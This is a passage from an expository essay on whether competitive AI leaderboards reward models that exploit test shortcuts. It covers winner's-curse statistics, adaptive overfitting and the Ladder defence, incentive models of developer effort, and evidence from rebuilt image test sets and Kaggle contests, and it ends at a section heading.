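# Do competitive leaderboards select for models that exploit shortcuts?

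## What the question asks and what would answer it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores, or by the votes of people who compare the models' answers. A high rank on a well-known leaderboard brings a developer attention, and perhaps customers and funding. An old complaint is that leaderboards favour models that exploit flaws in the test over models that have the ability its makers meant to measure. This complaint combines several claims, some much easier to establish than others, and a given experiment usually bears on only one of them.

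### Benchmarks, test sets and leaderboards

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace modern benchmark design to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which began judging AI projects by their results on unseen data in the late 1980s. They list four components: a problem, a dataset split in two, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early benchmark, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. Developers may use the training images however they like, but should use the test images only to score the model. On a test like this, the score is the share of test items the model gets right.

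That share is a fair estimate of how the model would do on endless further items from the same source, provided that the test items had no influence on the model, were drawn independently from that source, and are numerous enough. A claim about an ability such as reasoning also requires the items to represent that ability, which psychologists call construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 53% of the papers offered any evidence of it. They use GSM8K as a worked example. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, using grade-school word problems scored by exact match with the right answer. The score directly measures performance on those problems, and any claim about reasoning has to be inferred from it.

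Leaderboards for today's general-purpose models often combine results from many tests. In October 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that is a weighted average of nine evaluations in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. No model led on all nine evaluations. The top two were only one point apart, so a modest change in the weights could swap them.

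Developers act as though a high place on a leaderboard is worth having. Company heads recite their scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, to shareholders, according to the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI test. It also notes that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Ranking has become a business too. LMArena, which runs a widely cited leaderboard, has OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

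It is less clear whether rank itself attracts users. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption, but better models would tend to rank higher and sell more even if buyers ignored leaderboards. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. Seven named recommendations from peers as their main guide, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards, though the researchers in natural language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked systems. The participants were students and postdocs recruited largely through one university department, so the interviews are a poor guide to what corporate buyers do. They are still a reason not to assume that everyone choosing a model follows the rankings.

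### Shortcuts and artefacts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a very simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned where stars appear and nothing useful about their shape.

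The link between corner and label is a dataset artefact, a regularity that comes from how someone made the test and makes it possible to get answers right without the intended skill. The network's reliance on corners is a shortcut, a way of scoring well on the test that fails once the artefact is gone. A shortcut can also exploit a weakness in the scoring software, and then it fails once someone fixes the weakness. At least three rules would have earned a high score on the original pictures: sorting by shape, by corner, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on pictures from the same source can distinguish these rules.

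The network in this experiment learned to use the shortcut without any competition, because ordinary training settles on whatever feature predicts the labels. Evidence that models use shortcuts is therefore not enough to show that leaderboards select for models that do.

### What goes into a score

A model can get a test item right for several reasons, and it helps to sort them into four parts.

Intended skill is the ability the benchmark's makers say they measure. Any model that has picked up on artefacts in the benchmark gets additional answers right by using them.

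Chance fit occurs when the items on a test happen to suit a model. The model at the top of a long list has probably had more luck than most, which statisticians call the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks on which 173 models had scores. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each, and measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full set. After rescaling for sample size, they concluded that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Thirteen of the 173 models belonged in a top tier whose order the data could not determine. Few benchmark papers let readers detect such luck,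 since only 16% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Chance fit can also build up when developers try many versions of a model on the same public test and keep whichever scores best. This gradual fitting to the test's chance features is called adaptive overfitting. Keeping the questions secret does not in itself prevent it, because developers who can submit repeatedly still learn from the scores which versions suit the test. The plain winner's curse does not require this feedback and arises even when every model takes a secret test only once.

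The last part is credit unrelated to solving the task as set. The answers may have been in the training data (contamination), or the grader may pass work that is wrong. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across five benchmarks, removing only the tasks with major faults moved scores enough to affect ranking decisions. A faulty task can also fail a model that did the work properly, so such a shift measures how faulty the test is, and only indirectly how much any model gained from the faults.

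Different studies bring out different parts. Leaked answers and grading flaws need separate rows here, because they fare differently when someone writes new questions.

| Part of the score | On a fresh test set | Study that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended skill | Stays | Several tests of the same ability that share no artefact |
| Artefacts | Stay | A cue-free test; a model that sees only part of each item |
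| Chance fit | Disappears | A fresh test set; resampling of the old items |
| Leaked answers | Disappear, if the new items are really new | A fresh test set; items written after training ended |
| Grading flaws | Stay, if the grader is the same | An audit of the tasks, the grader and the models' work |

A fresh test set here means new items collected by the same recipe as the old ones. That is the natural way to check for overfitting, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out exactly what it can detect. Write L for a model's error rate, S for the old test set, S′ for the new one, and D and D′ for the endless supplies of possible items behind each. Then

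L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of having tuned the model to the old items. The second is the distribution gap, which appears if the new items differ systematically from the old, for instance by being harder. The third is ordinary sampling error. An artefact of the recipe itself lowers all four error rates and cancels out of every bracket, so researchers cannot detect it with this comparison, however many new items they collect.

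### A worked example

Suppose a cue gives away the answer on 60% of a test's items. Model A ignores the cue and solves 80% of all items by skill. Model B has the skill to solve only 60% of items, cued or not, but it has learned the cue and so gets every cued item right. B scores 60 points on the cued items and 24 on the rest (60% of the remaining 40), for a total of 84%, which ranks it above A.

Suppose someone now collects a new test set by the same method. The cue is again on about 60% of the items, and A again scores about 80% and B about 84%. If the two models' errors are independent, A would come out ahead by chance on roughly one 500-item test in twenty, and less often on larger tests. A researcher who saw these results would rightly report that nobody had overfitted the old test, but the wrong model would still rank first.

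A scores 80% and B scores 60% on a test without the cue. If the researcher instead reverses the cue so that it points to a wrong answer, and B still follows it, B earns only the 24 points from the uncued items.

Two details of this example also apply to real cases. First, the contributions of skill and the cue overlap. B could have solved 60% of the cued items by skill, so the cue adds 24 points to its score, not 60. Second, B outranks A only if the cue is common enough. B's score is c + 0.6(1 − c), where c is the share of items with the cue, and it passes A's 80% once c is above one half. With the cue on 40% of items, B would score 76%, which is well above the 60% it would score by skill alone but still below A.

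### Three readings of "select for shortcuts"

The mildest claim is that leaderboard scores are inflated, as B's 84% is. A stronger claim is that the rankings are wrong, with B placed above A. The strongest is that leaderboards misdirect development, so that A's developers see B at the top and spend the next year training their model to exploit cues.

Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. If A also learns the cue, it scores 92% and B scores 84%. Both scores are too high, but the better model still leads. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, uses this distinction to separate two uses of a test. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs its actual error rates, while someone choosing between two methods needs only their order, which may still be roughly right on an overfitted benchmark.

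A researcher can show inflation with as little as one model and two versions of a test, one with the artefact and one without, that are otherwise equally hard. The versions are difficult to match, and if the one without the artefact is harder, a lower score on it doesn't show that the model relied on the artefact. A partial-input baseline, such as a model that sees only the answer options and not the question, avoids this problem. If it beats chance, the items contain a giveaway, but that doesn't show whether the models on the leaderboard use it.

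Showing that shortcuts affect rankings requires testing many models on both versions of the benchmark. Their scores must fall by different amounts, and the differences must be large enough to reverse the order by more than sampling error would. Two models trading places in the top tier of SWE-bench Verified would be very weak evidence, because their scores are too close to separate statistically. Showing that leaderboards select for shortcut use also requires evidence that models near the top rely on the cue more than equally skilled models ranked lower.

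A misleading ranking can affect both which existing models people choose and which new models developers build. A buyer who picks a top-ranked model that exploits shortcuts has selected a shortcut user but hasn't changed any model. A developer who sees that model win and trains the next one differently has changed which models exist. Inside the laboratory, developers do both when they choose among their own trial versions by benchmark score and build on the winner. Bean and colleagues describe how repeatedly choosing methods this way on one popular benchmark can lead to overfitting, even when developers act in good faith.

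In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) argued early on that the harm extends to how models are developed. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction often just insert "not". A random split puts this habit in both the training and test sets, so a ranking on that test rewards systems that absorb such patterns. Linzen complained that research on the systems' failures had little influence on what mainstream researchers built. However, his paper argues about incentives and doesn't measure how developers respond to them.

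Such a measurement would have to follow successive models over time, on both the public test and a cue-free one. If public scores rise while cue-free scores stay flat, effort is probably going into the cue. If both rise, the leaderboard may be working as intended, or it may be slowing progress that a better test would have sped up. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a comparison, such as similar teams working towards different scores, or records of what developers kept and discarded because of their rank. Formal models of competition can predict where effort should go, but researchers still have to check whether it goes there. A leaderboard can also misdirect effort when its ranking is correct. If every developer spends half its budget on the same cue, the order may never change, even though half the work is useless outside the test.

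## What theory predicts when many developers compete on one score

The size of the winner's curse, the part of the top model's score due to luck, follows from simple statistics. Predicting whether developers will work on skill or shortcuts takes further assumptions about costs and rewards, and published theoretical models give different predictions where those assumptions differ.

### Luck in picking a winner

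Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a model would answer 80% of all such items correctly. Its score on this test has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Now suppose the developer trains 27 equally good versions of the model, tests them in private and publishes only the best score. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be on average about two standard errors above the mean, or about 82.5%, and the extra 2.5 points are luck. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 1.5 points with five to about 4.1 with 1,000.

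Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, which makes the gain smaller. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variants share part of their luck, and that part cannot put one ahead of another. The expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to 1.7 points when ρ is 0.56 and 0.8 points when ρ is 0.9. The variants may also differ in quality. If their true accuracies have the same 1.3-point spread as the luck, the winner of 27 independent variants scores about 3.6 points above the average variant, and half of that lead comes from higher true accuracy. Private testing can therefore both inflate a score and find a better model.

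Outsiders usually don't know how many hidden variants a developer had or how similar they were, so they can't simply subtract the effect of luck from the score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead take a published lead over a rival and ask how many hidden variants there could have been before the lead stopped being good evidence that the developer had anything better than the rival.

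They assume normally distributed scores and take the worst case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. Let M be the lead of the best of k variants, in units where each model's score has a standard deviation of one. Then

P(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))ᵏ],

where ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is the luck that all the leads share because they have a common rival and common ancestry. The kth power is the chance that none of the variants leads by more than m. For each assumed ρ, Yang and Chen find the largest k that keeps the whole probability at or below 5%, and they call the resulting graph a sensitivity curve. If the curve stands at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead would still count as evidence with up to 17 hidden variants, provided that no two of them correlate less than 0.56. They use the lowest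 correlation because a single odd variant among many near-copies still gives the developer another chance at a lucky score.

Yang and Chen's reference case is 27 variants, the number Meta tested privately before one release. If variants correlate with the rival at 0.5, a lead has to clear the same threshold as with 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on how alike the 27 are. The right correlation is hard to determine, though. Among five fine-tuned versions of a small open Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba, it was 0.90 when all test items were pooled. It fell to 0.46 when GSM8K and MMLU were averaged with equal weight, because GSM8K is much smaller and supplied 91% of the chance variation. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, it rose to 0.92.

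They then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. In its first version, a model ranked directly above one from a different provider in 394 cases. In 391 of these, the lead was too small to pass an ordinary 5% test, even with no hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. When they assumed 27 variants with correlations of at least 0.56, their method supported none of the other three leads. Two failed, and one fell outside the range where the method works, though it passed a cruder correction that needs no assumption about correlation. The first-placed model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would pass with 27 variants only if every pair correlated at 0.69 or more, or at 0.85 or more after allowing for errors in the other estimated quantities. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passed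 every check.

The audit shows that hidden selection could matter for only a few of these leads, because ordinary sampling error had already made the rest uninformative. It doesn't show that the ranking as a whole is wrong, since neighbouring models are the hardest to tell apart and a lead without statistical support may still be in the right direction. First place is also uncertain. *The Leaderboard Lottery* puts the chance that the reported winner is the best model at between 0 and 58%, based on simulated data calibrated to the second version, with resampled prompts.

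### Learning from the scores

Yang and Chen's guarantee covers only variants that the developer fixed in advance. A developer who designs each variant after seeing the last one's score can do much more damage.

If k models are fixed before anyone sees a score, a standard bound puts all k scores on an n-item test within √(log(40k)/(2n)) of the models' true accuracies with 95% probability. On 1,000 items, this margin is 7.3 percentage points for a thousand models and 9.4 for a million. The error is of order √(log k / n), so one test can be used to evaluate a very large number of models.

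When developers see each score before choosing their next model, the bound has to cover many more models. A test of n items has n + 1 possible scores, and a developer may respond to each with a different model. After k rounds, a single strategy could have led to as many as (n + 1)ᵏ models. The error bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which makes it of order √(k log n / n). With 1,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the bound is larger than the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing.

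*The Ladder* (2015), by the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes an attack that shows the danger is real. In a slightly simplified version, a contestant submits k sheets of random answers to a yes/no test with n items, keeps the sheets that scored above half, flips every answer on the others, and submits the majority vote of all the sheets. After the flips, each sheet agrees with the hidden answers very slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. On 1,000 items the vote scores about 60% after 100 sheets and about 79% after 1,000, while the best single sheet would reach only about 54% or 55%. On new items the vote would still score 50%. The inflation is of order √(k/n), which is close to what the weak guarantee permits.

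Their remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the feedback. The leaderboard announces a new best score only if it beats the old one by more than a set step η, and it rounds the announced score to a multiple of η. Otherwise the contestant sees the old best again. Random sheets then reveal almost nothing, because hardly any of them produces an announcement. The general protection follows from the counting argument. There can be only about 1/η announcements, so the number of possible histories grows far more slowly with k. Choosing η to balance rounding error against sampling error gives a total error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

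The error again grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but it shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test items. Halving it therefore takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for a set of models fixed in advance. The guarantee also covers only the best score so far, not the accuracy of lower scores. The method also hides small real improvements. With a one-point step, it would have withheld some of the 2025 records on SWE-bench Verified.

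None of these bounds covers artefacts, which help a model as much on new items as on old ones. A model that exploits artefacts could therefore rank first even on a leaderboard that runs the Ladder perfectly.

### Where developers put their effort

Economists have long studied what happens when someone pays for a measure that captures only part of what they want. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A school that bases teachers' pay on pupils' test scores, for example, may get more drilling and less attention to curiosity.

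Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt this model to benchmarks. A lab chooses a list of efforts a, such as amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning. A matrix A gives the effect of each activity on each test item, so the item scores are Aa plus noise. The leaderboard publishes a weighted sum of them, with weights v. Effort costs ½aᵀCa, which means that each further unit of an activity costs more than the last. The lab does best where marginal reward equals marginal cost for every activity, Aᵀv = Ca, and so its effort is

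a = C⁻¹Aᵀv.

Developers put their effort where it raises the published score most easily, and the items' social value doesn't enter the formula. The benchmark's designer can influence effort only through the item weights, v. Haupt and colleagues derive the best weights as v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ measures how readily the items improve, w is their social value, Σ is the noise and r is the lab's risk aversion. With a single item of improvability x and noise s, this becomes xw/(x + rs), so an item that is noisy or hard to improve should get less weight than its social value alone would suggest. But reweighting helps only if skill and shortcuts raise scores on different items, or on the same items in different proportions. If a shortcut works equally well on every item that tests the skill, no choice of weights will favour the skill.

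In the simplest version of that case, a unit of skill work and a unit of shortcut work each add one point to the score, but the cost coefficient is 4 for skill and 1 for the shortcut. If the lab earns p per point, the formula gives p/4 units of skill work and p units of shortcut work, so the shortcut supplies 80% of the gain. Doubling p doubles both amounts and leaves the shortcut's share at 80%.

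The table works this through with a prize of 10 per point, and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Points from skill | Points from shortcut | Shortcut's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic case | 2.5 | 10 | 80% |
| Prize doubled to 20 | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Prize of 20, shortcut runs out after 5 points | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Customers also pay 30 per point of skill | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Shortcut work makes skill work dearer | 0 | 10 | 100% |
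| Basic case with the shortcut removed from the test | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |

The gains from a shortcut are often limited, because a cue can only help on the items that contain it. Once developers reach that limit, a larger prize increases only their work on skill. Revenue from customers who notice real quality also shifts effort towards skill, but a larger leaderboard prize then shifts it back. With other cost curves, the share of effort spent on shortcuts would change with the prize even without these complications. For example, a skill that needs a large initial investment might attract no work until the prize is big enough.

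The basic case doesn't support the claim that leaderboards misdirect research, because the lab does 2.5 points' worth of skill work whether or not the shortcut exists. Fixing the test would save money and make the score a more accurate measure of skill, but it wouldn't produce any more skill. The shortcut takes effort away from skill work only if the two compete for resources, such as the same engineers or a fixed computing budget. In the fifth row, each unit of shortcut work adds one to the marginal cost of skill work, and the lab stops doing skill work. Removing the shortcut from the test would bring back the 2.5 points of skill.

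Real costs are hard to observe, so Haupt and colleagues used a family of four-billion-parameter models to estimate which kind of training would most cheaply raise the score on each item of several standard benchmarks. Fine-tuning on example answers was cheapest for half the items, reinforcement learning for a third and pretraining for only 14%. They conclude that plain averaging would steer labs towards whatever fine-tuning can improve. They may well be right, but fine-tuning can also teach real skills, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the cheap improvement would carry over to a better test.

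### Competing for rank

A fixed reward per point leaves out the other developers. On a leaderboard, one model can only move up if another moves down.

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) assume that each developer has a model of fixed quality and chooses how much benchmark-specific training to add, with a reward that depends only on rank. They also assume that a better model scores higher after the same training, that further training helps less and less, and that a weaker model's disadvantage doesn't shrink as the target score rises. Under these assumptions, if the developers reach a point where none would gain by changing its amount of training, the ranking is correct and nobody is doing any benchmark-specific training. Training that doesn't move the last-place model up the ranking earns its developer nothing, so that developer stops. The developer one place up then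 doesn't need the training to stay ahead and stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top.

However, such a resting point may not exist. If overtaking the next model costs less than the higher place is worth, some developer will want to train, and the only possible resting point disappears. Chen and colleagues therefore see the main danger as an endless race to tune for the benchmark, rather than a stable but wrong ranking. Their theorem doesn't describe the ranking during such a race, which they think is the current state of leaderboards. It also doesn't cover developers who randomise their choices.

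A model can overtake another with very little extra training. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted curves to the results. The curves implied that 18 extra training steps (144 examples) were enough to change the ranking. If the evaluator first gave every model the same 3,000 steps of training, the number needed rose to 384,668. Differences in reward matter most when scores are close together, as they are on a test that nearly every leading model has mastered.

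This suggests that leaderboards should avoid large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their contestants choose between creative effort, which pays off more for abler contestants, and mechanistic effort, such as trying many standard settings, which works equally well for everyone. An earlier version of the paper, *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, describes mechanistic effort as improving a model's fit to the contest task without improving true generalisation. Low-ability contestants put in more mechanistic effort when competing than when working alone, but no more creative effort. Abler contestants put in more of both. When the differences between prizes grow, the group that adds only mechanistic effort shrinks.

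In Chen and colleagues' game, quality is fixed, so a larger prize can encourage only benchmark-specific training. Qiu and colleagues let contestants improve quality, and a large enough prize makes that worthwhile for more of them. Which game better describes a leaderboard could depend on how long developers have to respond. A leaderboard that rewards a quick round of fine-tuning before a release is closer to the first game, while one that shapes several years of research may be closer to the second.

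Qiu and colleagues' result also counts against the idea that shortcut users should fill the top ranks. In their equilibrium, abler contestants perform at least as well on average as less able ones, and the weakest are the ones who rely entirely on mechanistic effort. They found a similar pattern in about 1,500 publicly shared scripts from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Expert contestants used more creative techniques than others but about as many mechanistic ones. A language model classified the techniques, though, and contestants who share their code may not be typical. Not all mechanistic work is a shortcut either, since careful tuning can also improve a model on new data. In the theory, however, if AI tools make mechanistic work productive enough, everyone relies on it and performance stops revealing ability.

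Developers also choose which abilities to compete on. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model labs that divide investment among areas such as coding and mathematics to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. In their model, the reward rises smoothly with the size of a model's advantage, and a stable outcome exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough. If tiny advantages decide almost every comparison, the labs can keep overtaking one another indefinitely, much as in Chen and colleagues' game. Labs with similar strengths tend to build similar models, while labs with different strengths may specialise. Raman and colleagues report that Kate Donahue and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2026 paper that scoring by ordinary win rate encourages similar models, while some weighted versions encourage specialists.

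In data from LMArena, Raman and colleagues found that a lab trailing the leader by 10 more points in a category improved by 4.8 more points there at its next major release. This is consistent with labs working on their weak spots because rivals are ahead, though they might have done so without a leaderboard. The theoretical model does not treat shortcuts separately, and a lab could close a gap in a category by learning what voters like or by getting better at the task.

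A developer can also enter more than one model. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a developer that values first place in a category, such as open models, as well as first place overall has reason to enter models that could never win the main ranking. Extra entries can also affect the ranking if a model's score depends on which other models it faces.

### How many tests a developer would have to train on

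Many leaderboards combine dozens of tests, which should make them harder to exploit. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training a model on a test is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate higher. The paper measures how hard a leaderboard is to exploit by the number of voters a developer must bribe to win.

If a leaderboard ranks models by average score, a developer's best plan is to train on the tests where its model has the most room to improve and stop once the gains close the gap with the leader. For example, a model that trails the leader by an average of 5 points across MMLU's 57 subjects needs 285 more points in total. If it scores 40% on each of its five worst subjects, raising those scores to 100% could add 300 points, which is enough to close the gap.

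Ranking by mean win rate, the share of models that a model matches or beats, averaged over the tests, makes this much harder because winning a test by a huge margin counts no more than winning it narrowly. Finding the smallest set of tests to train on is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardness gives little protection in practice, since the researchers solved the cases they studied with standard software. The number of tests needed gives more protection. They computed that number for each of 22 models on MMLU's subjects and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests.

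| Ranking rule | MMLU: median subjects needed, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard: median tasks needed, of 24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These figures assume that training on a test brings the model to a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere, so real developers might need to train on more tests. They are also medians over all models, including weak ones. When models are ranked by average score, 14% of the MMLU models could reach the top by training on five subjects or fewer, but this estimate is very uncertain because there are so few models.

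Mean win rate, however, depends on which models are on the leaderboard, so adding or withdrawing one can change the order of the others. Partly for this reason, HELM's developers replaced it with average score on one of the large public evaluation suite's leaderboards in 2025. A scoring rule that resists training on the tests may therefore be easier for developers to manipulate by entering extra models.

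### When a leaderboard would select for shortcuts

Consider first a leaderboard that merely picks among models that already exist. Suppose skill and shortcuts contribute independently to the scores, and both contributions vary normally across models. Ignoring luck, the share of the winner's expected lead that comes from shortcuts is

σ_H² / (σ_S² + σ_H²),

where σ_S and σ_H are the standard deviations of the skill and shortcut contributions. If skill varies by 2 points and shortcut use by 1, shortcuts supply 20% of the lead. If skill later varies by only half a point while shortcut use still varies by 1, they supply 80%. A leaderboard can therefore get worse at finding skill without anyone becoming more dishonest, simply because the leading models have become equally capable. Something like this may be happening: Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the first and tenth models on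 LMArena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. But that is a gap in ratings, and they did not measure how much of it came from skill.

Even in the 80% case, the winner is on average slightly more skilled than the field. A high score indicates lower skill only if the models that use shortcuts most also tend to be less skilled. In this simple model, the correlation between the skill and shortcut contributions to the score must be below −σ_S/σ_H, which is −0.5 when skill varies half as much as shortcut use. If more capable models are also better at finding flaws in a test, the correlation is positive and the leaderboard still selects for skill, though the scores are inflated.

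Competition shifts labs' effort from improving skill to exploiting shortcuts only under certain conditions. Shortcuts must earn more points than skill for each additional unit of money or time, and must not run out early. The leaderboard's reward must be large compared with what the lab earns from real quality. Work on shortcuts must also use people or computing power that would otherwise have gone into skill. Even under these conditions, the ranking may still be correct, because shortcuts change the order only if some labs can exploit the test with less money or time than others, or are more willing to exploit it.

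## Evidence from newly collected test sets and competition archives

In the worst case, a developer who keeps resubmitting to one public test can push a score far above the model's real accuracy. By 2019, some famous benchmarks had been in constant use for ten or twenty-five years, so researchers could check whether anything like this had happened. Some rebuilt the old tests with new items, and others studied contests whose organisers had kept part of the test hidden.

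### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1,000. Recht and colleagues made a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, paid crowdworkers to select those that showed each class, and kept 10,000.

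All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When allowed five guesses per image, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

The order of the models hardly changed on the new tests. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet, the models ranked first and fourth had been 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. If the later models' gains had come from adaptive overfitting, they should have shrunk on new images.

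Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. To show how much this affects scores, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photos. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test when an average of 73% of crowdworkers had selected each image, 3.2 points lower when the average was 85%, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93%. A small change in how people filter photos can therefore move scores by about as much as all the progress in convolutional networks, then the standard type for images, after AlexNet's breakthrough in 2012.

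They also offered a simple model of why the order survives. Each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers the quantity in brackets by the same amount for every model and so leaves the order unchanged.

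The published accuracies fit this account well. On CIFAR-10, one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1% and the best from 98.4% to 95.5%. After inverting Φ, both drops are about 0.45 units. The steep slope of 1.69 is therefore mostly a ceiling effect, because the same shift lowers accuracy less when a model is near 100%, and it is weak evidence that newer models are more robust. On ImageNet, the shift was 0.32 units for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model. If overfitting caused the whole difference between these shifts, it would account for about 1.5 points of the best model's score, while that model had beaten AlexNet by 26 points.

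This comparison would miss overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling out such overfitting would probably require new items from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Items held back from the start

The creators of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the other 50,000 from the original archive and used them to recheck 25 years of results. The published error rates were slightly off, but the ranking of the classifiers was broadly reliable.

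"Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits" attributes the broadly reliable ranking of classifiers to testing them all on the same digits. Suppose two classifiers each get 99% right on 10,000 digits. If they took separate tests, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.14 points. If they take the same test and exactly one of them is right on 0.5% of the digits, the standard error is 0.07 points, because an unusually easy or hard set of digits affects both scores. A shared test can therefore measure the difference between two models more precisely than it measures either model's accuracy.

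Kaggle's archive allows the same check on a much larger scale. In a typical contest, Kaggle randomly divides the test items into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers to all the items and see their public score during the contest, but the private score decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Because the split is usually random, the two parts should be about equally hard, so a gap too large to be luck points to overfitting. With a rebuilt test, a gap could also arise because the new items are harder.

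Public and private scores agreed closely in most contests, with little or no sign of overfitting. Among the top submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the public test items, any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy.

A few contests did show large gaps, and most of these had an obvious flaw. In one, contestants decoded brain recordings from seven people, and the organisers had split the data by person instead of at random. Another, on the sentiment of reviews, had 400 items in the public part and only 100 in the private part. With 100 items, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so chance alone can produce a sizeable gap. A third had only 209 items in each part.

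The Kaggle results show that scores were barely inflated, but they are weaker evidence about rankings. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because when hundreds of contestants have nearly equal scores, tiny random differences can move them many places. Kaggle also rewards contestants for their private scores, which gives them a reason not to overfit the public ones that developers don't have when their public score is the final result.

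### Why repeated use did so little damage

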